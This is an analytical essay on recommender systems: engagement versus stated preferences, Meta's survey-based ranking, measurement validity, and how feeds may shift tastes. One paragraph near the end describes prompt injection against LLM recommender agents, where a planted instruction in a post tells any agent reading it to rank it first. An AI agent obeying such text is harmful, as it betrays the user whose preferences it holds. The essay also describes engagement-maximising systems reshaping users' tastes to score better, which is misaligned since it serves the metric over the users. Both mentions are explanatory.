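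Engagement can also be harder to fake than a stated preference. Ruth can easily say that she wants to learn Spanish, but watching a twenty-minute lesson takes twenty minutes of her time. Milli and colleagues observe that economists have usually trusted people's choices more than their answers, partly because answers may not predict behaviour and partly because participants may try to please the researcher. The case for trusting choices is stronger for watching than for clicking, which takes almost no time or effort. But the time Ruth spends watching shows only that something got her to spend it, and she could spend the same twenty minutes on a clip that holds her attention after she wants to stop.

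Engagement often matches what people say they want. On X, the posts people liked and reposted tended to express their stated values. On Twitter, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. In a poster about their model, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one. This is plausible because few people watch calculus tutorials on impulse.

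Their paper proves that if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, choosing the content with the longest sessions is nearly as good for users as choosing the best. Suppose no clip has a moreishness above 0.05, every clip's value is within 0.1 of 3, and Ruth's best possible session is 5 clips long. The proof guarantees that she loses at most about 1.2 of a benefit of roughly 10. To rely on this guarantee, an engineer has to know that the clips meet these conditions, and session lengths alone don't show whether they do.

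Few critics want platforms to stop using engagement altogether. The earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* explicitly rejects that idea and points to a method that interprets each kind of engagement consistently with what users say they want. If people who repost a clip usually say they wanted it, and people who reply to one often say they didn't, the platform can give more weight to reposts without surveying everybody. Reducing unwanted content may also reduce engagement less than one might expect. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others on Twitter, in which moving posts hostile to political opponents down the feed didn't reduce how much people liked and shared.

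### Are stated wishes truer, or just more flattering?

Perhaps Ruth says she wants to learn Spanish because she likes to see herself as someone who learns languages. If so, her midnight viewing is better evidence of what she wants, and a feed full of Spanish lessons would suit only the person she imagines herself to be. Researchers who compare what people say with what they do often treat the stated preference as the real one, and Kleinberg and colleagues define it that way in their model.

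The Twitter audit gives some reason to doubt that people's answers are merely flattering. Participants trying to look fair-minded would presumably have asked to hear from their opponents. Instead, their answers produced a feed with fewer posts from opponents and about as many attacks on them. People seem to have been fairly candid about preferences that weren't especially admirable. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference rather than only an impulse. Replacing clicks with survey answers would not remove every bias that critics object to, because people would choose some of those biases on reflection.

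The strong agreement between people's stated values and their reposts is harder to interpret. It might mean the stated values are sincere, since people act on them. But reposting is public, and people may both repost things and profess values to present themselves in a certain way. Replies are public too, so wanting an audience's approval can't fully explain the agreement, although arguing with a stranger is also a way to show what one stands for.

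In the experiments on ideal preferences, people said they were less willing to pay for a service that ignored their ideals, which we wouldn't expect if those ideals were only for show. But people don't always pay when they say they would. They also enjoyed the recommendations based on their actual preferences more than those based on their ideals, so someone who thinks that welfare consists in pleasant experiences could reasonably read the experiments as a defence of recommending the sensational article.

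Contrasting words with behaviour can also mislead, because people act to control their own later behaviour. Ruth might set a time limit on the app, turn off autoplay or delete the app altogether. These choices reveal her preferences as much as an hour of ramen clips does, and they mean giving up clips she knows she will want at midnight. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more people switch on break reminders while a platform is pushing up engagement, the engagement is probably against their interests. Their poster also cites research by Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman that compares ordering groceries online with buying them in person, and renting DVDs by post with streaming. Such comparisons are useful because both sets of data record choices that differ mainly in how far ahead people make them.

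A platform could test Ruth's remark about Spanish in the same way, by letting her choose at noon what her feed will show her at midnight. If she picks ramen even at noon, her interest in Spanish is probably not very strong. If she picks Spanish and watches it, the problem was mostly what the feed showed her late at night. If she picks Spanish at noon but switches to ramen at midnight, the result is harder to interpret. In the model, her noon choice is the one that reflects what she wants. But people can also plan too strictly, and at noon she may have forgotten how tired she is by the end of the day.

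## Can a system find out by asking?

In the Twitter audit, researchers asked people whether they wanted each of about twenty tweets, then ranked the tweets by their answers. A platform can't do this for a whole feed, because users would have to watch every clip before the software could rank it, and they would soon stop answering. Platforms that use surveys therefore ask some people about a few clips, then train a model to predict what everyone would say about the rest.

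### From one question to a score for every clip

In January 2026, Meta described how it surveys viewers of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Every day it picks some viewing sessions at random and shows one question about a video the person has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Picking at random matters because if the question appeared only after a like, Meta would get no ratings for videos people watched without pressing like.

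Many people ignore the question, so Meta weights the answers to correct for who was sampled and who replied, much as propensity weighting corrects a viewing log. But if people who found a clip dull are less likely to answer, weighting by age or activity won't correct for that.

Meta's main ranking model already predicts events such as likes and shares for each person and video. A much smaller model takes those predictions as inputs and learns which combinations went with a high answer. Suppose only 30% of people say a video matched their interests when they were likely to finish it but very unlikely to share it, and 70% say so when they were also fairly likely to share it. The small model can then estimate the probability that Ruth's next clip matches her interests, even if nobody has answered a question about that clip. Clips with a high probability get a modest boost in the ranking, and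 clips with a low one move down.

The survey changes how the system interprets behaviour, but most of its data about Ruth is still behaviour. If her log looks the same after an hour she wanted and an hour she regretted, the model will give her the same scores after both.

Meta compared the survey model with an older heuristic for guessing people's interests. It measured precision and recall by comparing the videos each method labelled as matches with the ones people said matched.

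| | Older heuristic | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These are Meta's own figures. The 48.3% applies only to that one heuristic, not to engagement in general. The survey model relies on predicted engagement too, and it does much better.

The figures also reveal something Meta didn't report. If $A$ is accuracy, $P$ precision and $R$ recall, the share of tested videos that really matched people's interests must be

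$$\frac{1-A}{1-2R+R/P}$$

Both columns give a match rate of about 39%, so a rule that never labelled anything a match would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the heuristic. The survey model is a real improvement on the heuristic, but the heuristic is a weak baseline. Out of 1,000 videos, the model would label about 411 as matches, 151 of them wrongly, and would miss 133 actual matches.

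In A/B tests with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta gives no margins of error. The better ratings show that the model's predictions work in a live feed, but they can't show that the survey question was a good one, because the model learned to predict answers to that same question.

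### Three ways of asking

Ruth could truthfully say that a ramen clip matched her interests a great deal but wasn't worth her time. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, who all work at Meta, compared three questions on a large social media platform. They collected answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, asking each question separately and including videos that people had skipped.

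| Name | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely the person is to return to the platform for more posts like this | 63,708 |
| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |

The researchers averaged each person's answers within a category of content and correlated the averages. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time and 0.58 with answers about interests. Squaring these gives the share of variation the measures have in common, about 40% and 34%, so the choice of question matters a good deal. The pattern also varied by content. For videos about learning, motivation or do-it-yourself, answers about returning correlated more strongly with answers about time (0.69) than with answers about interests (0.55). For celebrities, technology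 and fashion, they correlated more strongly with answers about interests (0.65) than with answers about time (0.51).

Answers about returning overlapped little with engagement. The researchers measured this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and found values below 0.15 for every signal. They conclude that the answers add information that behaviour doesn't contain, which may be right, but the measure is a weak test of it. Unless the researchers rescaled the values, an action that people take on 2% of videos can't score above about 0.14 bits, even if it matches the answers perfectly. Random answers would also overlap very little with engagement.

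A better reason to think the answers aren't noise is that they helped predict who would come back the next day. A model given 28 days of each person's behaviour and various other details was right 78% of the time. Adding the person's answer about returning raised this to 83%. The other two questions made no significant difference.

To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate $p$, the probability that someone would call themselves likely or very likely to return for more posts like this one. They left out neutral answers. The estimate then adjusts the existing score:

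$$\text{final score} = \text{old score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } p > 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - p) & \text{if } p < 0.38 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Engineers choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a clip with an old score of 0.50 would rise to 0.55 if $p$ were 0.8, stay at 0.50 if $p$ were 0.6 and drop to 0.41 if $p$ were 0.2. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the positive predictions above it were correct, and the lower threshold so that 60% of the negative predictions below it were correct. So roughly two in five of the demoted clips could be ones that people would have come back for.

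A 14-day A/B test produced these changes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% ± 0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% ± 0.095 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% ± 1.3 |

The paper describes these changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only percentages make sense for sessions per user. A rise of 0.030% is one extra session for about every 3,300. Ranking by a question about coming back barely changed how often people came back, but it had a much clearer effect on how often they complained.

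### Does the question serve the user or the platform?

Critics could object that a question validated by whether people return measures the platform's interest, and the results give this objection some support. Of the three questions, the one about time is probably the closest to whether Ruth was better off for watching, yet it did not help predict her return. A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict retention would therefore discard it. A casino using the same method might well find that asking customers whether they will be back predicts their return better than asking whether the night was worth it.

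The best reply is that returning to an app is better evidence that it benefits the user than staying on it. Ruth decides whether to reopen the app the next day, when no clip is playing. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, her reflective self makes that decision, and it won't open an app that would leave her worse off on balance. The system also asks about particular posts, so she can say no to a clip she watched to the end. It would also be odd for users to report and dismiss fewer posts if the ranking served only the company.

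That reply is reasonable, but it sets a low standard. In the model, Ruth keeps returning as long as her expected benefit is above zero, so her return doesn't show whether the feed gives her a benefit of 9 or is a more compulsive one that gives her 6. Outside the model, people also open apps out of habit. Bakhshi and colleagues limit their claim to short-term return and say their results don't establish longer-run value to users.

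A platform could test the objection by continuing to ask both questions. If it ranked videos by the answers about returning and fewer people then said their videos were worth the time, the company's interest and its users' interest would have diverged.

### What does an answer measure?

Nobody can observe a user's true satisfaction and check questionnaire answers against it. Engineers often skip this problem. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), for example, describes the answers as sparse but of high quality because they directly reflect "true satisfaction". Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and depression. They call something that can't be observed directly a construct, and a measure has construct validity to the degree that it captures the construct and not something else.

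Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, applied this approach to recommenders, treating value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and users' actions as evidence about it. Their method needs an anchor, one action whose meaning the designer assumes. For Twitter notifications, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. The model then estimates what every other action indicates about value.

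In a simplified version, if $b$ is some action,

$$P(\text{valued} \mid b) = 1 - \frac{P(\text{press} \mid b)}{P(\text{press} \mid \text{not valued})}$$

Suppose people press the button on 1% of notifications, and the designer assumes that they value half of all notifications. All the presses come from the other half, so people press it on 2% of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on 0.4% of the notifications whose links they followed, then they didn't value 20% of those notifications and valued the other 80%.

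This fails if an action itself makes a press more likely. People often open a notification to find out what it is and only then press the button. If they press it on 3% of the notifications they open, the formula gives a probability of −50%. Milli, Belli and Hardt had a similar problem when their model treated all actions as independent once value was known, and most of its probabilities came out negative. After they allowed for people opening a notification before judging it, they estimated the probability of value at 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video, 0.84 after following a link and 0.93 after a reply.

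That order looks sensible, but this is only one kind of evidence. Milli, Belli and Hardt take five kinds from the standard handbook on educational and psychological testing. The table shows how they apply to the question about returning.

| Kind of evidence | What it concerns | The question about returning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole construct | It covers one post at one moment, not an evening's viewing |
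| Cognitive processes | Whether people respond for the reasons researchers suppose | In interviews, seven of eight people consistently told it apart from the other two questions |
| Internal structure | Whether the parts relate to one another as expected | There is only one question, so there is little to check |
| Relations with other variables | Whether the measure goes with what it should | It correlates with the other two questions and predicts next-day return |
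| Consequences | Whether using the measure has good results | Complaints fell and sessions rose very slightly over 14 days |

This is fairly good evidence that the question measures whether people intend to return, but it doesn't yet show that the question measures what is good for them, because evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

Milli, Belli and Hardt tested only the internal structure of their own measure, and the high figure for replies shows why that isn't enough. People who reply in anger don't necessarily press "See less often", so the model would count their replies as a sign of value. Epstein and colleagues later suspected that angry replies had led X's feed away from its users' values. Comparing the model's estimates with survey answers could have helped to catch the problem.

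### Different answers from the same person

In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) asked people to rate the same films repeatedly and measured how much their ratings changed. The root mean squared difference ranged from 0.557 to 0.8156.

This inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be. Herlocker and colleagues named the limit the magic barrier, and Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive it. They treat a rating $r$ as the person's average rating of the film, $\mu$, plus noise $\varepsilon$ that averages zero. If a program predicts $f$, its expected squared error is

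$$E[(f-r)^2] = (f-\mu)^2 + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

Better software can shrink the first term but not the second. Suppose Ruth gives one film 3 stars half the time and 5 stars the other half, and always gives another film 4. The best prediction for both is 4. Its error is always 1 on the first film and 0 on the second, so its RMSE is $\sqrt{(1+0)/2}$, or about 0.71. If a program gets a lower RMSE on a set of Ruth's ratings, the improvement comes from luck or from fitting the noise.

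Large improvements look small close to the barrier. If a program's predictions are 0.3 stars away from Ruth's averages, its RMSE is about 0.77. Halving that distance lowers the RMSE only to about 0.72.

The barrier is lower than the figures from repeated ratings suggest, because the difference between two ratings contains the noise of both. Dividing those figures by $\sqrt{2}$ puts the barrier between about 0.39 and 0.58 for the people Amatriain and colleagues studied. The target for the Netflix Prize was an RMSE of about 0.86, so if Netflix's customers were similarly consistent, the winners' error was still some way above the barrier.

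Said and Bellogín describe a larger attempt to estimate the barrier. In 2011, 306 people on the German film site Moviepilot rated films a second time, producing 6,299 pairs of ratings. Said and Bellogín's formula measures how far each rating is from the average of its pair. With only two ratings, this captures half of the true variance on average, so it would put the barrier about 30% too low. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) extends the idea from RMSE to other measures of accuracy.

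Said and Bellogín count changes of taste and mood as noise, along with errors. If Ruth gives a slow film 5 stars on a free afternoon and 3 late at night, both ratings may be accurate, and a program that took the time of day into account could predict both. The barrier therefore depends on the information the program has as well as on Ruth's consistency.

Inconsistent survey answers also limit how accurate a model can appear. Suppose people give the opposite of their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 20% of the time. A model that always predicted people's usual answers would be right only 80% of the time, and Meta's 71.5% would look much better. Meta doesn't report how consistently people answer its question. Random inconsistency is less of a problem in training because it mostly averages out over thousands of answers. But if people tend to overstate their interest in worthy videos, more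 answers will only make the model better at predicting the overstatement.

### Sliders for values

A platform could ask people what they want their whole feed to be like, instead of asking about one clip at a time. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) gave users of X a slider from −1 to 1 for each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The software then multiplies each rating by the matching slider and adds up the results.

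If Ruth sets the weight for caring to 1 and the weight for power to −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for power scores 4 − 1 = 3. A post rated 5 for caring and 6 for power scores 5 − 3 = 2, so it ranks lower even though it expresses more caring. On average, the language model's ratings were slightly closer to the consensus of human raters than an individual rater's were.

The researchers ran two experiments in 2025 to find out whether people could recognise the results. In the first, 141 people saw pairs of feeds made from posts in their own "For You" feeds. One was in X's order and the other was ranked by a value that mattered to them, according to a questionnaire. Participants picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved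 one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more than one.

People can see the sliders' effect, though less clearly when several are used at once. The experiments don't show whether people were better off with these feeds or would have stuck with them. The value-ranked order was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, and the researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation does show that the sliders changed the feed a great deal, but it doesn't show that they improved it, since alphabetical order would probably be unrelated to X's order too.

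People's slider settings agreed moderately with their questionnaire answers (the average correlation was 0.39). But the sliders are too general to express some of Ruth's wishes, since none of the 19 values would distinguish a Spanish lesson from a French one.

### Instructions in words

Ruth could write "Spanish for beginners". *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) includes a basic way to act on a request like this. A language model reads what a user has said about the articles they like, then reads a new article and returns a probability that it would interest them. The model is instructed to make its best guess if it is uncertain, so it returns a number even when nothing the user said is relevant to the article. Engineers would still have to check whether those numbers are calibrated.

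Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, goes further and proposes "Attention Guardians" that would learn what people care about by talking with them. These would be language model agents, programs in which a language model uses other software and carries out several steps by itself. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used...*, describe what such a recommender would need. It would keep a description of Ruth's preferences that she could read and correct, and a history of what it had shown her. It would search many sites for items and rank them by reasoning about how well they fit the description.

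The strongest argument for asking is that people can say a lot that they can't express by clicking. Ruth could explain that she watched the ramen clips for her father, or ask for no more than three cooking clips on a weeknight. An agent could act on that immediately, while an ordinary feed would need weeks of scrolling to infer it and might never succeed.

Lazar and colleagues also argue that these agents wouldn't need data on behaviour, so users or regulators could forbid its collection without making the rankings worse. This claim is bolder and has less evidence to support it. They cite research by Ramos and others in which written profiles of people's preferences performed about as well as matrix factorisation, but that technique is old and platforms have better ones. People also can't always describe what they like. In the joke experiments, a system that used strangers' ratings predicted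 people's tastes better than their own friends did, without anyone explaining their sense of humour.

Lazar and colleagues argue for building such agents but do not test one, and they say the only decisive test is to build and evaluate complete systems. They accept that many people prefer a feed that demands nothing of them and that only a small minority use the controls platforms already provide, and they offer no easy solution. They also accept that the reasons a model gives for its choices may not fully reflect how it made them. If Ruth asks why she got a certain clip, the answer might lead her to correct a preference that had nothing to do with it.

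An agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or post, such as telling any agent that reads it to rank it first. A hijacked agent would hold a detailed account of what Ruth wants. Lazar and colleagues consider this threat serious but not clearly worse than the present situation. That is hard to assess without knowing how much the agent could do on her behalf. If it could buy things as well as recommend them, a bad choice could lose her money instead of just wasting a few minutes.

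Even a secure agent would face conflicting instructions. Ruth might write "only Spanish after eleven" at noon and "ramen, please" at midnight. Lazar and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat some preferences as nearly absolute and others as flexible, so Ruth could mark her noon instruction as a firm rule. But she would also need to decide whether she can cancel it at midnight. She may abandon a rule she can cancel within a week, but if she can't cancel it, the agent will sometimes refuse her when she has a good reason to want ramen.

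## What if recommendations change what people want?

Ruth can describe her tastes to an agent in detail, but earlier recommendations may have helped form them. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call a prediction's causal influence on the outcome it predicts "performativity". If a platform predicts that someone will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, that person becomes more likely to watch it. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a traffic app forecasts a clear road and drivers switch to that road and fill it.

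### The jazz listener

Suppose Ruth would enjoy half the jazz tracks and half the folk tracks a music app could play her. The app has no information about her taste in music, so it picks jazz by the equivalent of a coin toss. Each jazz recommendation then closes a tenth of the gap between her liking for jazz and 1, so that after $n$ recommendations

$$\text{liking for jazz} = 1 - 0.5 \times 0.9^{n}$$

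Her liking is about 0.83 after ten recommendations and 0.94 after twenty. If the coin had landed the other way, her liking for folk would have risen along the same curve, and the app would have been just as right about folk.

The usual checks wouldn't reveal this. An offline test on Ruth's recent listening would find that she likes 94% of jazz tracks, as predicted. Exploration wouldn't help either, because she would like only half the folk tracks the app tried, so jazz would still seem the better choice. To detect the change, the app would have to start many people like Ruth on either jazz or folk at random, then later offer everyone both. If each group preferred what it had started with, the recommendations must have caused the difference in taste.

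Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways for a prediction to become accurate. Let $\theta$ be a new model, $\phi$ the model it replaces, and $D(\phi)$ the data that people generate while the old model is in use. The new model's error once it is running is

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \bigl[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\bigr]$$

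The first term is the error under existing conditions, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in error from changing people's behaviour, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. A model that predicts Ruth will like every jazz track is wrong 50% of the time at first and 6% of the time after twenty tracks, and the whole improvement comes from steering.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish a stable model from an optimal one. A model is stable if no other model does better on the data that people generate while it is running. It is optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that people would generate while that model was running. Suppose that Ruth could have come to love folk even more than jazz. The jazz model could still be stable, because nothing she did after it started would count against it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare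 stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

Performativity also weakens calibration as evidence. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people would react to them. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Suppose an app forecasts that a share $p$ of drivers will take a bridge, and a share $0.8 - 0.6p$ then take it. A forecast of 50% comes true.

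Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that engineers can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however people react to them, but that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in what happens. As an extreme case, suppose Ruth trusts an app so completely that her chance of liking a film equals the match score it displays. If the app gives every film 50%, she likes half of them, and if it gives every film 100%, she likes them all. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both cases, yet the app needs no information about Ruth or the films to produce them.

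### Preference amplification

Ruth's change in taste is only an assumption in the jazz example. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Facebook and Harvard built a fuller model to examine when a recommender and its user would push each other toward extremes.

The recommender uses matrix factorisation to compute a score $s$ from two lists of numbers, one for the user and one for the item. It converts the score into a predicted chance of a like, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is 50% when the score is 0. It picks items at random but favours those with high scores, and a setting $\beta$ controls how strongly it favours them. After each reaction, it adjusts the user's list to reduce its prediction error.

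The user's real chance of liking an item differs slightly from the prediction. For positive scores it is

$$\pi = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\bigl(1-\sigma(s)\bigr)\,r(s) \qquad r(s) = 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how easily exposure influences the user. For negative scores, the factor $1-\sigma(s)$ becomes $\sigma(s)$, and the drift $r(s)$ lowers the chance instead of raising it. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and a clip's score is 0.7, the system predicts a like with probability 67%, but the real chance is 83%. The system has underestimated the user's interest, so it raises the score. At a score of −0.7, it predicts 33% when the real chance is 17%, so it lowers the score.

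Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items differ enough to cover every feature the system tracks, this process has only one resting point, where the system predicts 50% for everything. From any other starting point, the numbers in the user's list grow overall with every expected update. If the features are also uncorrelated, every score moves further from zero, so mild likes and dislikes become strong ones.

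This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the user always reacts a little more strongly than the system predicts, so the system keeps correcting itself in the same direction. If $\gamma$ is 0, the predictions are already right and nothing drifts. The proof can't establish whether real people have a $\gamma$ above 0. Continual growth can also be extremely slow. At a score of 3, the gap between the real and predicted chances is only about 0.002 percentage points.

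Simulations, some starting from real film and song ratings, showed the same movement toward extremes. It was faster for users with a higher $\gamma$, and the range of recommendations narrowed faster when $\beta$ was higher. In one simulation, the system found problematic items for users inclined to like them even when such items made up only 0.1% of the stock. The system reached these items through acceptable ones that resembled them. Making the system learn more slowly reduced the narrowing.

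The researchers also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender, with 37,000 users in each group. They chose users if, according to a classifier, more than a quarter of the videos they were shown in a week probably contained borderline nudity. For one group, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. That group saw progressively less of this material, and its members' likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

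This result was useful to Facebook, but it isn't evidence that the recommender had changed anyone's tastes. The experiment measured what people saw and how much they interacted, but didn't test whether they had come to like borderline videos more. The rise in engagement may even count against the theory. If repeated exposure had given these users a strong taste for such videos, we would expect engagement to fall when most of the videos were removed. Perhaps the system had been showing people more of these videos than they wanted.

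### Have real feeds changed anyone's tastes?

Newer experiments are often much larger, but they also rarely measure tastes directly. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, compared a frozen version of the company's recommender with one that engineers kept improving. The experiment covered 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. The improvements increased viewing and moved it from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles. The researchers attribute this to better matching, because they assume that each viewer has a fixed liking for each title and that a recommendation only makes the title more likely to be chosen. But viewers who had acquired a taste for less famous titles would also watch more of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether recommendations change what people like.

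A campaign to help people sleep shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. A short-video platform had celebrities record videos urging viewers to go to bed, and boosted them between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that this group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and its overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

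Luo and colleagues argue that the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. Because it rarely showed these users videos about them, it had collected too few reactions to correct its estimate. The reminders led to more reactions, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos. On this account, the effect lasted because the system's estimates improved, not because people's tastes changed.

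That explanation is credible, and the researchers support it by comparing different kinds of content, and by comparing users with different earlier exposure. But it assumes people already had a taste that the earlier logs hardly recorded. A week of celebrity videos might also have given some people a new taste for celebrities, and their reactions could look much the same.

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested what happens when a platform replaces its personalised feed with random posts. The experiment involved 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but Kalra attributes this mainly to reduced use of the platform by people who were more interested in such posts. When these people did come across toxic posts, they engaged with them more than before. Their interest evidently didn't depend on the algorithm constantly supplying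 such posts. Years of earlier recommendations could still have partly created that interest, and an experiment on existing users can't undo their influence.

The clearest evidence of lasting influence concerns political opinions rather than tastes in content. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction. It made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers found no significant effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility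 toward the other side.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right* recounts an earlier study with Meta during the 2020 election, which similarly found that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. On X, people had begun following conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept following them after it was off, so feeds may influence opinions even if turning the algorithm off changes little.

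The jazz example has the same asymmetry. If Ruth's liking for jazz has reached 0.94, it stays there when the recommendations stop, so an experiment that switched them off then would find no effect. Such null results are therefore weak evidence that a feed never influenced anyone, although they do show that removing it won't quickly reverse any influence it had. There is still little strong evidence either way about tastes in music, films or clips.

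### Penalising the change

Companies could try to estimate these effects before releasing a new recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They are especially concerned about systems trained to maximise engagement over many steps. Such a system can score better by making people easier to satisfy, for example by shifting their tastes toward material the platform has plenty of.

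Their method starts with logs of what people were offered and what they chose. A model learns to estimate each person's preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the researchers assume a rule that connects preferences to choices, and train the model until its estimates predict the choices well. They can then simulate the new recommender. The recommender offers a list, the model predicts what the person picks and how their preferences change, and the process repeats.

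The simulated preferences need something to be compared with. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, which they call "safe shifts". One is the preferences the person started with. The other is how those preferences would develop under a recommender that picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender at all. If $x_t$ is the item chosen at step $t$, $u_t$ the person's preferences under the new recommender and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the baseline preferences, the distance from the baseline is

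$$D = \sum_t E\bigl[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\bigr]$$

Each product is the item's value under one set of preferences. The distance is large if people value what they chose much more than they would have with the baseline preferences. To penalise unwanted changes, the researchers train a recommender to choose items that score well under the person's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had if they had received random recommendations.

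They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. They designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a system could gain by moving users toward those tastes. The table shows the total value of the chosen items, measured by each standard.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
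|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system without a penalty got the most engagement, but only because it had changed what people liked. Judged by their original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. Adding the penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss. The two long-term systems ranked the same when the researchers trained them on the learned model of users instead of the true simulated users.

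These results show that the method can reduce departures from a chosen baseline, but not that users would be better off, because the penalised systems were trained partly to maximise the scores in the last two columns. Real people's preferences also depend on much more than their feeds, and Carroll and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over.

The baseline is the harder problem. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would ask how someone's preferences would develop if that person had access to all content and could take it all in. Since nobody can, they use random recommendations instead. But random recommendations also change preferences, and how they do so depends on what the platform offers. If a tenth of the music app's tracks are jazz, twenty random tracks would raise Ruth's liking for jazz to about 0.59 on average. If half are jazz, they would raise it to about 0.82. Twenty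 jazz recommendations bring it to 0.94 in either case, so her liking exceeds the baseline by 0.35 in the first case and only 0.12 in the second, even though the app has done the same thing to her in both.

Kalra's experiment suggests a further difficulty, because some people given random posts used the platform less. Their tastes under a random feed would partly reflect what they did with their time elsewhere. That might be a good baseline, but a model trained on the platform's logs has little evidence about how tastes develop off the platform.

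Using Ruth's initial preferences avoids these problems but treats any development in them as suspect. It also assumes that her tastes were her own when measurement began, though an older recommender may already have shaped them. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that keeps people's preferences fixed. They combine baselines as a hedge, and accept that this will sometimes penalise a harmless recommender.

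### Earlier, later or endorsed?

Suppose Ruth first hears free jazz as noise, but after six months of recommendations she loves it. The app wasted her time if we judge by her earlier tastes, but introduced her to some of the best music she knows if we judge by her later ones. Most of us would use her later tastes, as we would for someone who has learned to like olives or difficult novels. If we always judged by earlier preferences, we would have to count a good deal of education as harm.

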